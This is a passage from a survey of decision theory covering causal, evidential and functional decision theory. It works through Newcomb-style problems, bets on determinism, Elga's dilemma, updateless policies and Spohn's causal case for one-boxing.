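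But most agents don't choose at random. To explain why they should reason as if they did, Price appeals to the idea that deliberation crowds out prediction. If you knew about an earlier state that was supposed to be correlated with your act, you could break the correlation by choosing the other act. This part of the argument is weak, because the reasons for thinking that agents can't predict their own choices were not very strong. An agent who has learned that the lesion affects people like her in ways they can't detect has no obvious justification for treating her choice as random.

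### Which comes first, causation or good reasons?

Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, apply this view to Newcomb's problem through an example by Michael Dummett. Dummett imagines finding that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. After months of this, with no ordinary explanation, he thinks it would be rational to keep saying it. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!". The envelope already contains a bill or it doesn't, and staying silent saves tuppence either way, so it dominates, just as taking both boxes does.

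A causal decision theorist will say that saying "Click!" can't affect what is already in the envelope. Price and Liu ask how she knows. If she means that causes never come after their effects, she has to explain why a rational person should care about that rule when following it means getting more bills. If she means that saying "Click!" would be irrational, she can't also use the lack of causation to show this.

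Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, connects causation with deliberation without making Newcomb's problem the main issue. She starts from the claim that the fundamental laws of physics relate whole states of the world at different times and don't single out anything as a cause, so we need an account of what causes are and why we care about them. In her example, taking an umbrella causes Tamsin to stay dry if and only if Tamsin's deciding to take it in order to stay dry would be a good enough reason to believe that she will stay dry. The decision must come from proper deliberation, in which the agent's beliefs don't already settle what she will decide.

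This requirement also helps Fernandes explain why causes normally come before their effects. We deliberate before we decide, and she argues that this undermines the evidence our decisions would otherwise provide about the past. She regards this as a contingent fact about our world. She holds that any good theory of causation has to fit the connection between causation and the evidence decisions provide, but she doesn't insist that causation is nothing more than such evidence.

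The natural objection is that these views get the explanation backwards. Umbrellas keep off the rain, and that is why Tamsin's decision is a good reason to expect her to stay dry. Causes also existed long before anyone was around to deliberate.

Price accepts that there were causes before there were agents, and compares causes with chances. Radioactive atoms had chances of decaying before anyone had opinions about them, but Lewis still thought that we couldn't explain what chance is without mentioning reasonable confidence. Price and Liu add that the usual order of explanation, which treats causation as wholly independent of rational choice, makes it a mystery why rational choice should always follow causation. They don't mind if others keep the word "cause" for its ordinary use, so long as those people admit that the rational act in Newcomb's problem is then to take one box.

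The reply is better as a challenge than as a defence of one-boxing. Causal decision theorists can say that causation matters because an act that makes no difference to whether you get what you want is no use for getting it. Someone who could see into Dummett's envelopes would tell him each time to save his tuppence, whatever was inside. But Price and Liu can answer that this takes for granted what would have been in the envelope if he had kept quiet, which is what they dispute.

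## What if the past and the laws already settle the choice?

Determinism makes it even harder to say what would have happened if someone had acted differently. It holds if the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at any one time imply its state at every other time.

Suppose determinism is true and you didn't raise your hand. The laws and the state of the world ten thousand years ago together imply that you didn't. So if you had raised your hand, the laws or that ancient state would have been different. You can't affect either, so by the principle of intervention both should keep the probabilities they had. Schwarz points out in *Decision-making under determinism* that facts outside your control can jointly imply what you do, so you can't hold all of them fixed while you consider doing something else.

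Lewis's non-backtracking counterfactuals resolve the conflict by allowing a breach of the laws. In the nearest world where you raise your hand, history is the same until just before you do. Then a "small miracle" happens, such as a neuron firing when the actual laws imply that it won't. The deletion rule for causal graphs does much the same. This is usually harmless, because people rarely care whether an act would have required a tiny breach of the laws, but Ahmed devised bets that give them a reason to care.

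### A bet on the past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie is certain of determinism, but thinks she is free to take either bet. If *p* is her confidence in P, then by the principle of intervention Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Bet 1 is therefore worth $9 more whatever *p* is. But she knows in advance that if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, and that if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed concludes that she should take Bet 2 and that CDT is false.

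The payoffs have the structure of Newcomb's problem. Suzie is $11 better off if P is true, whichever bet she takes, and this $11 corresponds to the million. Bet 1 leaves her $9 better off than the other bet, whether or not P is true, and this $9 corresponds to the thousand. The distant past acts as a perfect predictor. A causal decision theorist who would take both boxes from a perfect predictor could therefore take Bet 1 for the same reason.

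Schwarz does so, hesitantly, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*. He thinks the wording of the case makes Bet 2 look better than it is. If P means only that the past causes Suzie to take Bet 2, she can arguably make P false by taking Bet 1, and then CDT recommends Bet 2 as well. Ahmed's precise version avoids this. Suzie raises her hand to take Bet 1 and lowers it to take Bet 2, and P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, implies, given the actual laws, that she lowers it. Schwarz thinks the phrase "the actual laws" brings the ambiguity back. He also asks how Billy would find out whether P was true. If Billy watches her hand, the payoff depends on what she does now, which she certainly controls. If the money really depends on the ancient state of the world, Schwarz thinks it is better for her to raise her hand and take Bet 1.

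### A bet on the laws

Schwarz takes Ahmed's other case more seriously. In the version Williamson and Sandgren (2021) give in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, a scientist is finishing a paper on whether a deterministic system of laws, L, governs the universe. Her evidence makes her almost certain that it does. She has to affirm or deny L in the conclusion, and she cares only about being right, so she should obviously affirm it.

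With Lewis's counterfactuals, however, CDT permits her to deny it. If L is true and she affirms it, then denying it would have taken a small miracle. L would then have been false, and her denial correct. Leaving aside some far-fetched ways for L to be false, there are three possibilities:

| | If she affirmed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she will affirm it | Right | Right, because L would be false |
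| L is true and she will deny it | Wrong, because L would be false | Wrong |
| L is false | Wrong | Right |

Whenever affirming L would be right, denying it would be right too. Suppose she is 90% confident in L and thinks that, if L is true, she is equally likely to affirm or deny it. She should then be 45% confident that affirming L would be right and 55% confident that denying it would be right.

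The philosopher Cian Dorr defends counterfactuals that keep the laws and change the past instead. On his view, if you had raised your hand, the laws would have been the same, but the exact arrangement of atoms long ago would have been slightly different. The scientist should then affirm L, and Suzie should take Bet 2. Schwarz objects that even if the ancient state Suzie wants did obtain, it would not be because she lowered her hand, so it is unclear why that state should count in favour of lowering it.

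Williamson and Sandgren add that Dorr's approach only moves the problem from the laws to the past. Suppose the scientist is convinced of determinism, and her paper is about whether the universe was ever in a particular state. She is almost certain that it was. If the past would have been different had she written a different conclusion, the argument in the table applies to the past, and she may deny what she has excellent evidence for.

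### Elga's dilemma

A subtler version of CDT can't handle all these cases if it still values an act by its expected utility on the supposition that the agent performs it. Elga (2021) proves this in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* for every theory that values acts this way, whether it supposes the act by conditioning, by imaging, or in some other way.

Let D be a deterministic theory that you think is more likely than not. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, combined with D, implies that you raise your hand now. You are certain that you can't influence H or D. Elga asks what you should do in two separate problems:

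- *Betting on the laws*: raising your hand affirms D, and keeping it down denies D. You care only about being right.
- *Newcomb on the past*: you receive a large prize if H is true, and a small prize if you keep your hand down.

It seems you should affirm D in the bet on the laws. A two-boxer should keep her hand down in the Newcomb problem, since she then gets the small prize whether or not H is true.

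P_up(X) is the probability of X on the supposition that you raise your hand, and P_down(X) is its probability on the supposition that you don't. Affirming D is better only if P_up(D) is greater than P_down(not D). For keeping your hand down to be better no matter how small the small prize is, P_up(H) must be no greater than P_down(H).

If you raise your hand and D is true, H must be true as well, so P_up(H) is at least P_up(D). If you keep your hand down and H is true, D must be false, so P_down(not D) is at least P_down(H). Together with the condition for affirming D, this gives

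P_up(H) ≥ P_up(D) > P_down(not D) ≥ P_down(H)

which contradicts the condition for keeping your hand down. So no single way of supposing an act supports both choices.

Elga also proves a result about a single decision that limits the principle of intervention. Suppose H and D both keep their original probabilities whichever act you consider. The case where you raise your hand then requires P(D) to be at most P(H), and the case where you don't requires P(H) to be at most 1 − P(D). So P(D) can't exceed 50%. An agent who thinks D is more likely than not therefore can't apply the principle of intervention to both the past and the laws, at least if the agent considers only possible worlds.

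Elga sees three ways out: deny that you should affirm D, deny that you should take the small prize, or give up the idea that one way of supposing an act works for every decision. He thinks all three are viable but wishes he didn't have to choose. On the third approach, an agent might hold the laws fixed in one problem and the past in the other. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* develops a version of CDT that takes into account how counterfactuals depend on context.

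Joyce replies to Ahmed that if the deterministic theory is true, only one act is possible and the agent has nothing to decide, so the agent should compare its options assuming the theory is false. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives a case where this seems reckless. A bet on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. A bet on indeterminism pays $1 if indeterminism is true and loses $1,000,000 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, even someone who was almost sure of determinism should bet on indeterminism to win $1.

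### Opinions that shift with the choice

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco accepts both of the choices that are incompatible according to Elga's proof, and she keeps CDT's formula. She rejects the assumption that the agent evaluates its options with the same probabilities in both problems. As the man in Damascus found, an agent that leans towards an act gains evidence about anything correlated with that act. An agent that starts with the same opinions in both problems can therefore end up with different ones because the prizes differ.

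In Fusco's example, you live in Hoboken and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very reliable predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. You start out 75% confident that she expected you to stay, so staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going has an expected value of $3.75. As you settle on staying, you become more confident that the money is in Hoboken, which raises the expected value of staying further.

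Now suppose a predictor instead put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay, and you can collect another $5 in Secaucus. Going is $5 better whatever she predicted, so you go, and on the way you become confident that she expected you to go. You began both problems with the same opinions but ended with opposite ones.

Fusco treats D as a predictor of this kind. In the bet on the laws, you become confident that you will raise your hand and therefore that H is true, whereas in the Newcomb problem you become confident that you will keep it down and therefore that H is probably false. Elga could insist that you face both problems at once, but then the prizes are added together. If keeping your hand down pays $1,000 and a correct bet on D pays $2,000, keeping it down no longer dominates, so a two-boxer is free to raise her hand.

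This answers Elga's proof about two decisions, but his result about a single decision still applies. Suppose you are now sure that you will raise your hand, and are 90% confident in D. You must then be at least 90% confident in H. On the supposition that you keep your hand down, H and D can't both be true, as Fusco grants, so they can't both keep probabilities of at least 90%. Fusco applies the principle of intervention to the states in a decision problem, which gives the right answers if the states are D and not-D in the bet on the laws, and H and not-H in the Newcomb problem. The principle then holds only for the states that the prizes depend on. This comes close to using a different way of supposing in each problem, which was the last of Elga's three options.

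### Considering only acts that are possible

Kment rejects two-boxing in the Newcomb problem about 1900. He thinks causal decision theorists misunderstand why causation matters to choice. They think an agent should try to cause good outcomes. Kment thinks it should accept the facts that its decision doesn't affect and ask which option is best given those facts. If an agent is certain of such a fact, it should remain certain of it whichever act it considers. Suzie can't change the fact that the laws allow her to take Bet 1 only if P is false. If she holds this fixed, Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1.

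To evaluate an act on Kment's theory, the agent assumes that the act is compatible with everything its decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. Kment shows that the result is a mixture of EDT and CDT:

U(A) = w × (EDT's value for A if the choice is settled) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value for A if it is open)

A choice is settled if facts that the choice doesn't affect determine what the agent will do. *w* is the agent's confidence that its choice is settled, assuming that A is possible.

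Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, and the opaque box initially has a 50% probability of containing $1 million. If the agent is certain that its choice is settled, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. If it is certain that its choice is open, the expected values are $500,000 and $501,000, respectively.

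For an intermediate case, suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its choice is settled, and that it is equally likely to take one box or both in either case. Assuming that taking one box is possible excludes the 25% chance that the facts have settled on both boxes, so *w* = 0.25/0.75, or one third. The value of *w* is the same for taking both. One box is then worth about $663,000 and both are worth about $338,000. Taking both is better only if *w* is below about 0.1%, so the theory supports two-boxing only for people who are almost certain that their choices are open. Someone who thinks there is even a 1% chance that the choice is settled should take one box.

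It also makes the values jump suddenly. Suppose the agent is certain that the past gives one of its options a 99.99% chance but doesn't guarantee it. The values are still $500,000 and $501,000. If the agent becomes certain that the past guarantees its choice, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that this isn't surprising, because the agent's confidence in the million *given that an act is possible* also jumps at that point.

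His theory doesn't always support affirming a law that is probably true. Suppose an agent has these opinions about a deterministic law L:

- 60%: L is true, and the past and L settle that the agent will deny L.
- 10%: L is true, and the past and L settle that the agent will affirm L.
- 30%: L is false, and the choice is open.

The agent is 70% confident in L. To evaluate affirming L, it sets aside the 60% possibility, which leaves a 10/40 = 25% chance that it would be right. To evaluate denying L, it sets aside the 10% possibility, which leaves a 30/90 = 33% chance that it would be right. So it should deny L. Kment finds this verdict plausible on reflection, but anyone who thought Ahmed's bet on the laws refuted orthodox CDT may find it just as hard to accept.

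On this theory, the principle of intervention holds in full only for agents who are certain that their choices are open. Other agents remain certain of the facts they were already certain of, but the probability they assign to uncertain matters such as P can vary with the act they consider.

### Keeping the past and the laws

To hold both the past and the laws fixed, Williamson and Sandgren adapt Daniel Nolan's proposal that counterfactuals can be about *impossible* worlds. In the nearest world where the scientist denies L, the past and the laws are the same as in ours, even though they imply that she affirms it. That world contains a contradiction, but as few other impossibilities as it can. So if L is true, she would be right to affirm it and wrong to deny it. Affirming it is therefore worth P(L), and she should affirm it.

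This approach drops Elga's assumption that suppositions concern only possible worlds. H and D can then both keep their probabilities when you suppose that you keep your hand down, even though together they imply that you raise it. This preserves the principle of intervention but requires a theory of impossible worlds.

Readers who dislike impossible worlds can instead take the bet to be about the laws of the *actual* world. If the scientist had acted differently, a small miracle would have occurred in some other world, but the laws of the actual world would be the same. Williamson and Sandgren deny that a bet on the laws of whichever world the agent would have been in is a genuine decision.

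Both repairs make the bet on the past a bigger problem for CDT. With the past and the laws held fixed, Bet 1 clearly dominates, and Williamson and Sandgren agree with Ahmed that taking it is a mistake. They give a starker example, a bet that costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays $100 if you actually don't. If you turn it down, you get nothing. Someone who rarely gambles will think that she probably won't take it, so CDT recommends taking it.

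They deal with these cases by adding a rule from an earlier paper. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) describe Simone, who is 99% confident in a proposition about the past. If she bets on it, she wins a car worth $10,000 if the proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that if the proposition is true, the laws imply that she won't bet. CDT values the bet at about $9,900, even though she will lose $10 if she takes it and the laws hold.

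Their rule is to give no weight to an outcome if you know it would break the laws. For each act, you set aside the hypotheses under which that act would break the laws, and scale up your confidence in the rest. Betting is then worth −$10 to Simone, so she refuses. In the bet on the past, Suzie ignores the possibility that P is true when she evaluates Bet 1 and the possibility that P is false when she evaluates Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. Someone who believes in determinism but doesn't know which outcomes the laws exclude sets aside no hypotheses and follows ordinary CDT.

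The principle of intervention fails here because the probability of P depends on which bet Suzie is evaluating. Sandgren and Williamson hope to keep recommending two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that their theory supports it in every version.

Kment objects that the rule applies only when an outcome is completely ruled out. Suppose someone tossed a coin yesterday that had a 40% chance of landing heads, and you don't know how it landed. P is again the proposition that the past and the actual laws imply that you lower your hand. Raising your hand wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Lowering it wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. You could win or lose with either act without breaking any law, so the rule excludes nothing. If *p* is your confidence in P, raising your hand is worth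 0.6p + 0.4 and lowering it is worth 0.6p, so their theory recommends raising it. But if determinism is true, P is false whenever you raise your hand and true whenever you lower it. People who raise their hands therefore win 40% of the time, while those who lower them win 60%.

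## Should an agent intervene on its act, its policy or its decision procedure?

In most of the examples so far, an agent that treated its choice as an intervention imagined something outside itself setting its *act*. But the act is only the last step, after the agent reasons and reaches a conclusion. The agent could instead imagine its reasoning reaching a different conclusion, and anyone who had predicted that reasoning might then have made a different prediction.

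We can draw Newcomb's problem as a graph with three nodes: the agent's decision procedure, the prediction and the act. Arrows run from the procedure to both the prediction and the act. Suppose that the agent always does what its procedure concludes, that the predictor is right about the conclusion 90% of the time, and that the agent initially considers the two conclusions equally likely. The agent therefore starts out 50% confident that the million is there.

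Setting the act erases the arrow from the procedure to the act. The prediction doesn't change, so the probability of the million stays at 50%. Setting the procedure keeps its arrows to both the act and the prediction, so both change with it. The probability of the million is then 90% if the procedure outputs "one box" and 10% if it outputs "both".

| What the agent sets | Take the closed box only | Take both boxes | Better option |
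|---|---|---|---|
| The act | $500,000 | $501,000 | Both boxes |
| The procedure | $900,000 | $101,000 | One box |

Both rows apply the deletion rule correctly, so "treat your choice as an intervention" gives no definite advice until we decide which node represents the choice.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend the second row. They think of a decision procedure as a mathematical function, whose input is what the agent believes and observes and whose output is an act. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that an agent should choose as if setting the output of this function wherever anything runs or models it. If F(x) is the output of the agent's procedure when it has observed x, their formula amounts to

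EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. An agent applies the formula in four steps:

1. It includes F(x) as a variable in its model of the world, with arrows to whatever depends on it.
2. It sets F(x) to one of its options and works out what else would change.
3. It calculates the expected utility of the result, then does the same for its other options.
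4. It performs the option with the highest expected utility.

Pearl's formula for CDT differs from FDT's in two ways: the agent sets its act instead of F(x), and it conditions on what it has observed. Under FDT, an observation only changes which variable the agent sets, so an agent that observes y instead of x sets F(y) instead of F(x). A procedure can reason about its own output without circularity because the agent doesn't need to know the value of F(x) before it starts.

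The arrows from F(x) represent what Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. Two systems depend on the same function in this sense if they both compute it. For example, two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, although neither affects the other. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is only a coincidence, and painting one green wouldn't change the other. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent's procedure is also subjunctively dependent on it, even without running it, but the dependence is weaker if the model makes mistakes.

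A lesion doesn't compute or model anyone's reasoning, so under FDT its probability stays the same whatever the agent does. The agent therefore smokes. FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking, the combination Greene was looking for.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the lesion case is confused, however. If the lesion works by changing people's desires, the agent has to be ignorant of its own desires. And in a population of evidential agents nobody would smoke, so smoking wouldn't be correlated with the lesion. To separate FDT from EDT they prefer a case about a letter. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and may then write to ask her for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true, and tells her so:

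- There are no termites, and she will pay when she gets the letter.
- There are termites, and she will not pay when she gets the letter.

Once she has the letter, paying would prove that she has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. This is true even if she knows her own mind perfectly, so the tickle defence doesn't help. But her decision procedure affects only whether she gets the letter, not whether she has termites, so FDT recommends refusing, as CDT does. If the chance of termites is p, homeowners who would pay lose $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p) on average, and those who would refuse lose $1,000,000p.

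### Twins and Death

FDT and CDT can lead to different choices when someone else's behaviour depends on the agent's own decision procedure. Suppose the two players in Lewis's Prisoner's Dilemma are twins who reason identically. An agent following CDT holds the twin's choice fixed and defects by taking the visible $1,000. An agent following FDT considers what would happen if their shared reasoning led to a different conclusion. Each twin would get $1,000,000 if both cooperated but only $1,000 if both defected, so the agent cooperates.

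In Death in Damascus, intervening on the decision procedure changes both Death's appointment book and where the man goes. The man can't improve his chances by changing cities, so he stays and avoids the journey. He also has no reason to waver, since leaning towards one city doesn't make the other look safer.

Yudkowsky and Soares add an offer to the story. Survival is worth $1,000,000, fleeing costs $1,000 and Death's predictions are never wrong, but for $1 the man can buy a coin whose tosses even Death can't predict. A causal agent who has deliberated to equilibrium thinks he has about a 50% chance of surviving in either city, because he treats Death's location as independent of his own. The coin would also give him a 50% chance, so he doesn't think it is worth a dollar. Yet he knows that he will certainly die without it. An FDT agent would buy the coin.

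### Paying after the rescue

EDT also recommends taking one box, cooperating with the twin and staying in Damascus, so these verdicts don't show how far FDT departs from CDT. FDT disagrees with both CDT and EDT in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and offers to take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She can't make him pay, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he will. Dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

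Once he is in the city, paying has no further benefit, so under CDT he should keep his money. EDT agrees, because he already knows he has survived. If he can foresee this in the desert, he can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave him there. Under FDT, he compares two procedures. If his procedure concludes that he should pay after a rescue, he expects to lose

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

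If his decision procedure leads him not to pay, he expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. He therefore pays, even when he is safely in the city.

Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure. The predictor puts in the million if it forecasts that the agent will take only that box when it sees the money inside. If the agent sees the million, CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, for $1,001,000. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 behind, because the agent compares procedures without conditioning on the million it sees. With a 99% accurate predictor, a procedure that takes one box when the million is visible is worth about $990,000, and one that takes both is worth about $11,000. Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these people are responding to how the stories are told, since refusing to pay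 the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life.

FDT keeps a form of the principle of intervention. Anything that doesn't depend on the procedure's output, such as the lesion or the termites, keeps its probability. But FDT breaks the principle as originally stated, because the probability of the million changes even though the million is not an effect of the act. FDT also rejects the principle of opportunism. One could overlook this in the original problem because the agent doesn't know what the closed box contains. With transparent boxes, the agent can see that taking both would bring in another $1,000, and FDT still recommends taking only one.

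### Committing in advance

A causal agent might wish it could follow FDT. Suppose it hears about the original boxes the day before the predictor examines it, and can sign a contract forcing it to take only one. If the predictor is 90% accurate both for people who sign and for people who don't, signing is worth $900,000 and staying free to take both is worth $101,000. Under CDT, the agent should be willing to pay up to $799,000 for the contract, because signing would cause the predictor to make a different forecast.

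After the predictor has filled the boxes, signing a commitment to take one box would cost the agent $1,000 and change nothing else. CDT therefore recommends that the agent commit before the prediction, and take both boxes if it hasn't committed. The agent applies the same formula each time, but the acts have different effects. For the same reason, a causal agent that could rewrite its own reasoning today would want to take one box from any predictor that examines it tomorrow, but both boxes from one that examined it yesterday.

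Yudkowsky and Soares use commitments to argue that a predictor isn't like a lesion. Before the prediction, an agent following CDT would choose to commit to taking one box, but it would have no reason to commit to not smoking. They also object to CDT because, by its own standard, agents should stop using it. Making commitments takes foresight and can use up resources, whereas an agent following FDT acts as it would have committed itself to act.

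Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent can want to bind its later self. Their case is reasonable. A contract helps by removing an option, and an agent that hasn't signed one can still take both boxes. Wishing it had signed yesterday doesn't change what it can gain by taking both today. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people who predictably pass up this gain end up richer.

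### Could the function have had a different output?

If a function gives the output "one box" for a certain input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. An agent comparing its options under FDT therefore has to suppose something mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares think FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning. Their formula assumes we already have a graph that shows what depends on the function's output.

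Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that anyone can supply such an account. Mathematicians often suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, but they do so to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. By this standard, if the procedure had concluded "both boxes", the closed box would have been both empty and full.

It is also unclear how much else to change. Suppose FDT recommends one act in this problem and another act in a different problem. If changing the first recommendation would also change the second, an agent might choose an act in this problem because of what a different act would achieve in the other.

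One of Yudkowsky and Soares's two replies is that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be impossible for the conjecture to be false. This helps only if the agent is unsure what its procedure will conclude, but they describe an agent who is almost certain that she will take one box and still has to evaluate taking both.

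Their other reply is that CDT has a similar problem, because a deterministic agent can perform only one act but has to imagine performing others. They think a CDT agent has to imagine its body doing one thing while its decision procedure concludes another. Schwarz denies this, because a causal decision theorist who considers taking one box can suppose that her procedure concludes "one box" too, and it is possible for someone to reach that conclusion. He suggests that FDT's defenders could also use an ordinary supposition, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box in this situation".

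### Acts the agent knows are worse

Schwarz also objects that FDT can require an agent to do something that the agent knows will leave it worse off. This objection would remain even if someone solved the mathematical problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has written a program that will publish a secret unless her victim sends her $1,000. Publication would cost them $1,000,000 each, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

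Suppose the blackmailer wrongly predicts that 0.09% of the people who would refuse will pay. If the victim's decision procedure leads him to pay, he always gets the blackmail letter and loses $1,000. If it leads him to refuse, he loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. Under FDT he therefore refuses, even with the letter in his hand, although paying would then save him $999,000. If the blackmailer were wrong about 0.11% of the people who would refuse, refusing would cost him $1,100 on average and he would pay.

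Schwarz calls FDT's advice to refuse insane, because the victim is already facing blackmail and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table". FDT favors refusing because of cases where the letter never arrives, and in those cases the victim has nothing to refuse.

One of Schwarz's readers answered that someone who would refuse to pay will rarely get a blackmail letter, and never if the blackmailer predicts perfectly. Schwarz agrees that selfish people often do better on average under FDT, but he prefers to compare people who face the same decision, however they got there. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay do better. Schwarz and his reader disagree, as in the earlier dispute, about what to hold fixed when comparing winnings.

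Another reader argued that the person holding the letter can't assume he is real, since he might be the version of himself the blackmailer is imagining. Neal's argument about the simulated chooser is similar, but it requires a conscious simulation, whereas a blackmailer can predict someone without creating anything that thinks. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

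Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in that problem, not on which theory it follows. They haven't found a fair problem where FDT loses, but they lack a precise definition of fairness. Schwarz thinks a causal decision theorist could call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the result depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't control.

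He also offers a case where FDT seems to do badly. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT tells him to have children. A causal agent with the same father would remain childless and be happier. The first reader replied that FDT still makes it more likely that the man exists. But he already exists when he makes the choice, and having children can only make his life worse.

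Schwarz thinks that changing what agents care about is a better way to get some of FDT's advantages. A proud causal agent who would rather see his secret published than give in makes a poor target for blackmail. In Schwarz's version of the twin case, two prisoners serve one year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. A prisoner who cares equally about both sentences looks at the total, which is two years if both stay silent and ten years otherwise, so she can stay silent without giving up CDT.

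### Setting a policy

An agent could also set its *policy*, a rule that specifies what it will do for each thing it might observe. This option lies between setting the act and setting a function that others may also compute. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes the option explicit using mechanised graphs, in which each ordinary variable has an extra parent that determines how it responds to its other causes. An act's extra parent is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule to whatever determines the prediction.

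MacDermott and colleagues classify theories by whether the agent conditions or intervenes, and whether it does so on its act or on its rule. An agent that chooses an act takes its observations into account. An "updateless" agent chooses a rule, and compares rules without conditioning on what it has observed. Both changes are necessary. If an agent looking at two full boxes compared rules but held fixed that it sees the million, the million would be there under every rule, and taking both boxes would again be the best choice.

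They also distinguish two kinds of graph, physical and logical. Suppose the twins are two programs compiled from the same source code. In a physical graph, an intervention changes one copy and leaves the other alone. In a logical graph, it changes what the code does wherever it runs, so both copies change.

| Theory | How the agent evaluates an option | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Twin |
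|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on its act | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Sets its act | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Sets its act in a logical graph | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on its rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Sets its rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Sets its rule in a logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

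On this analysis, FDT combines two separable ideas, updatelessness and logical dependence. Updatelessness explains why FDT leaves the $1,000 in a transparent box, and updateless CDT also leaves it, without supposing anything impossible. Logical dependence explains why FDT cooperates with the twin, since changing one program's policy has no physical effect on the other.

The graphs also show why the transparent case needs careful wording. If the predictor forecast the agent's act, an agent could make any forecast wrong by taking both boxes if it saw the million and one box if it didn't. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having predictions depend on the agent's rule, for example on what it would do if it saw a full box.

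An experimenter could test the physical claims by assigning rules to people at random and recording how well they do. MacDermott and colleagues don't see how anyone could test the logical claims, even in principle, and call this FDT's "epistemic problem". They suggest that updateless EDT, which needs only observed correlations, is probably an adequate substitute.

The experiment would show what happens when people have a rule before the predictor examines them, but not that someone facing filled boxes could affect the prediction by adopting a new rule. The arrow from the rule to the prediction represents a causal effect only for the rule the agent had when the predictor examined it. Updateless CDT recommends the rule that would have been best at that earlier time, so it too rejects the principle of opportunism.

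*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) later extended these graphs to several agents who choose their rules in light of one another's, which adds arrows between the rules. Sjölander compares the variable for an agent's theory in his model to MacDermott and colleagues' decision rule, but says that they, unlike him, did not separate the agent's beliefs from the facts.

### A causal argument for one box

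Spohn was a committed two-boxer from 1976 until he came to think that two-boxers' usual reply to the taunt "Why aren't you rich?" was self-pitying. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) argues, using only ordinary physical causes, that a causal decision theorist should take one box. Most graphs of decisions include the act but not the state of mind that produces it. Spohn adds a node for this state, the "decision situation", which consists of the agent's beliefs, desires and intention.

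He begins with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you get the money whether or not you drink. By noon the scan will be over, so you will have no reason to drink. If you can foresee this, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink.

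Spohn answers that you can decide tonight to drink. That decision causes both the scanner's reading and your drinking tomorrow, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness. He counts you as having decided only if you also intend not to reconsider, so at noon you drink without thinking about it again.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If your decision situation causes both the prediction and the act, then deciding on one box causes the predictor to supply the million. A graph that leaves out the decision situation needs an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction. He calls this a "shadow arrow", which stands for the missing common cause, not backward causation.

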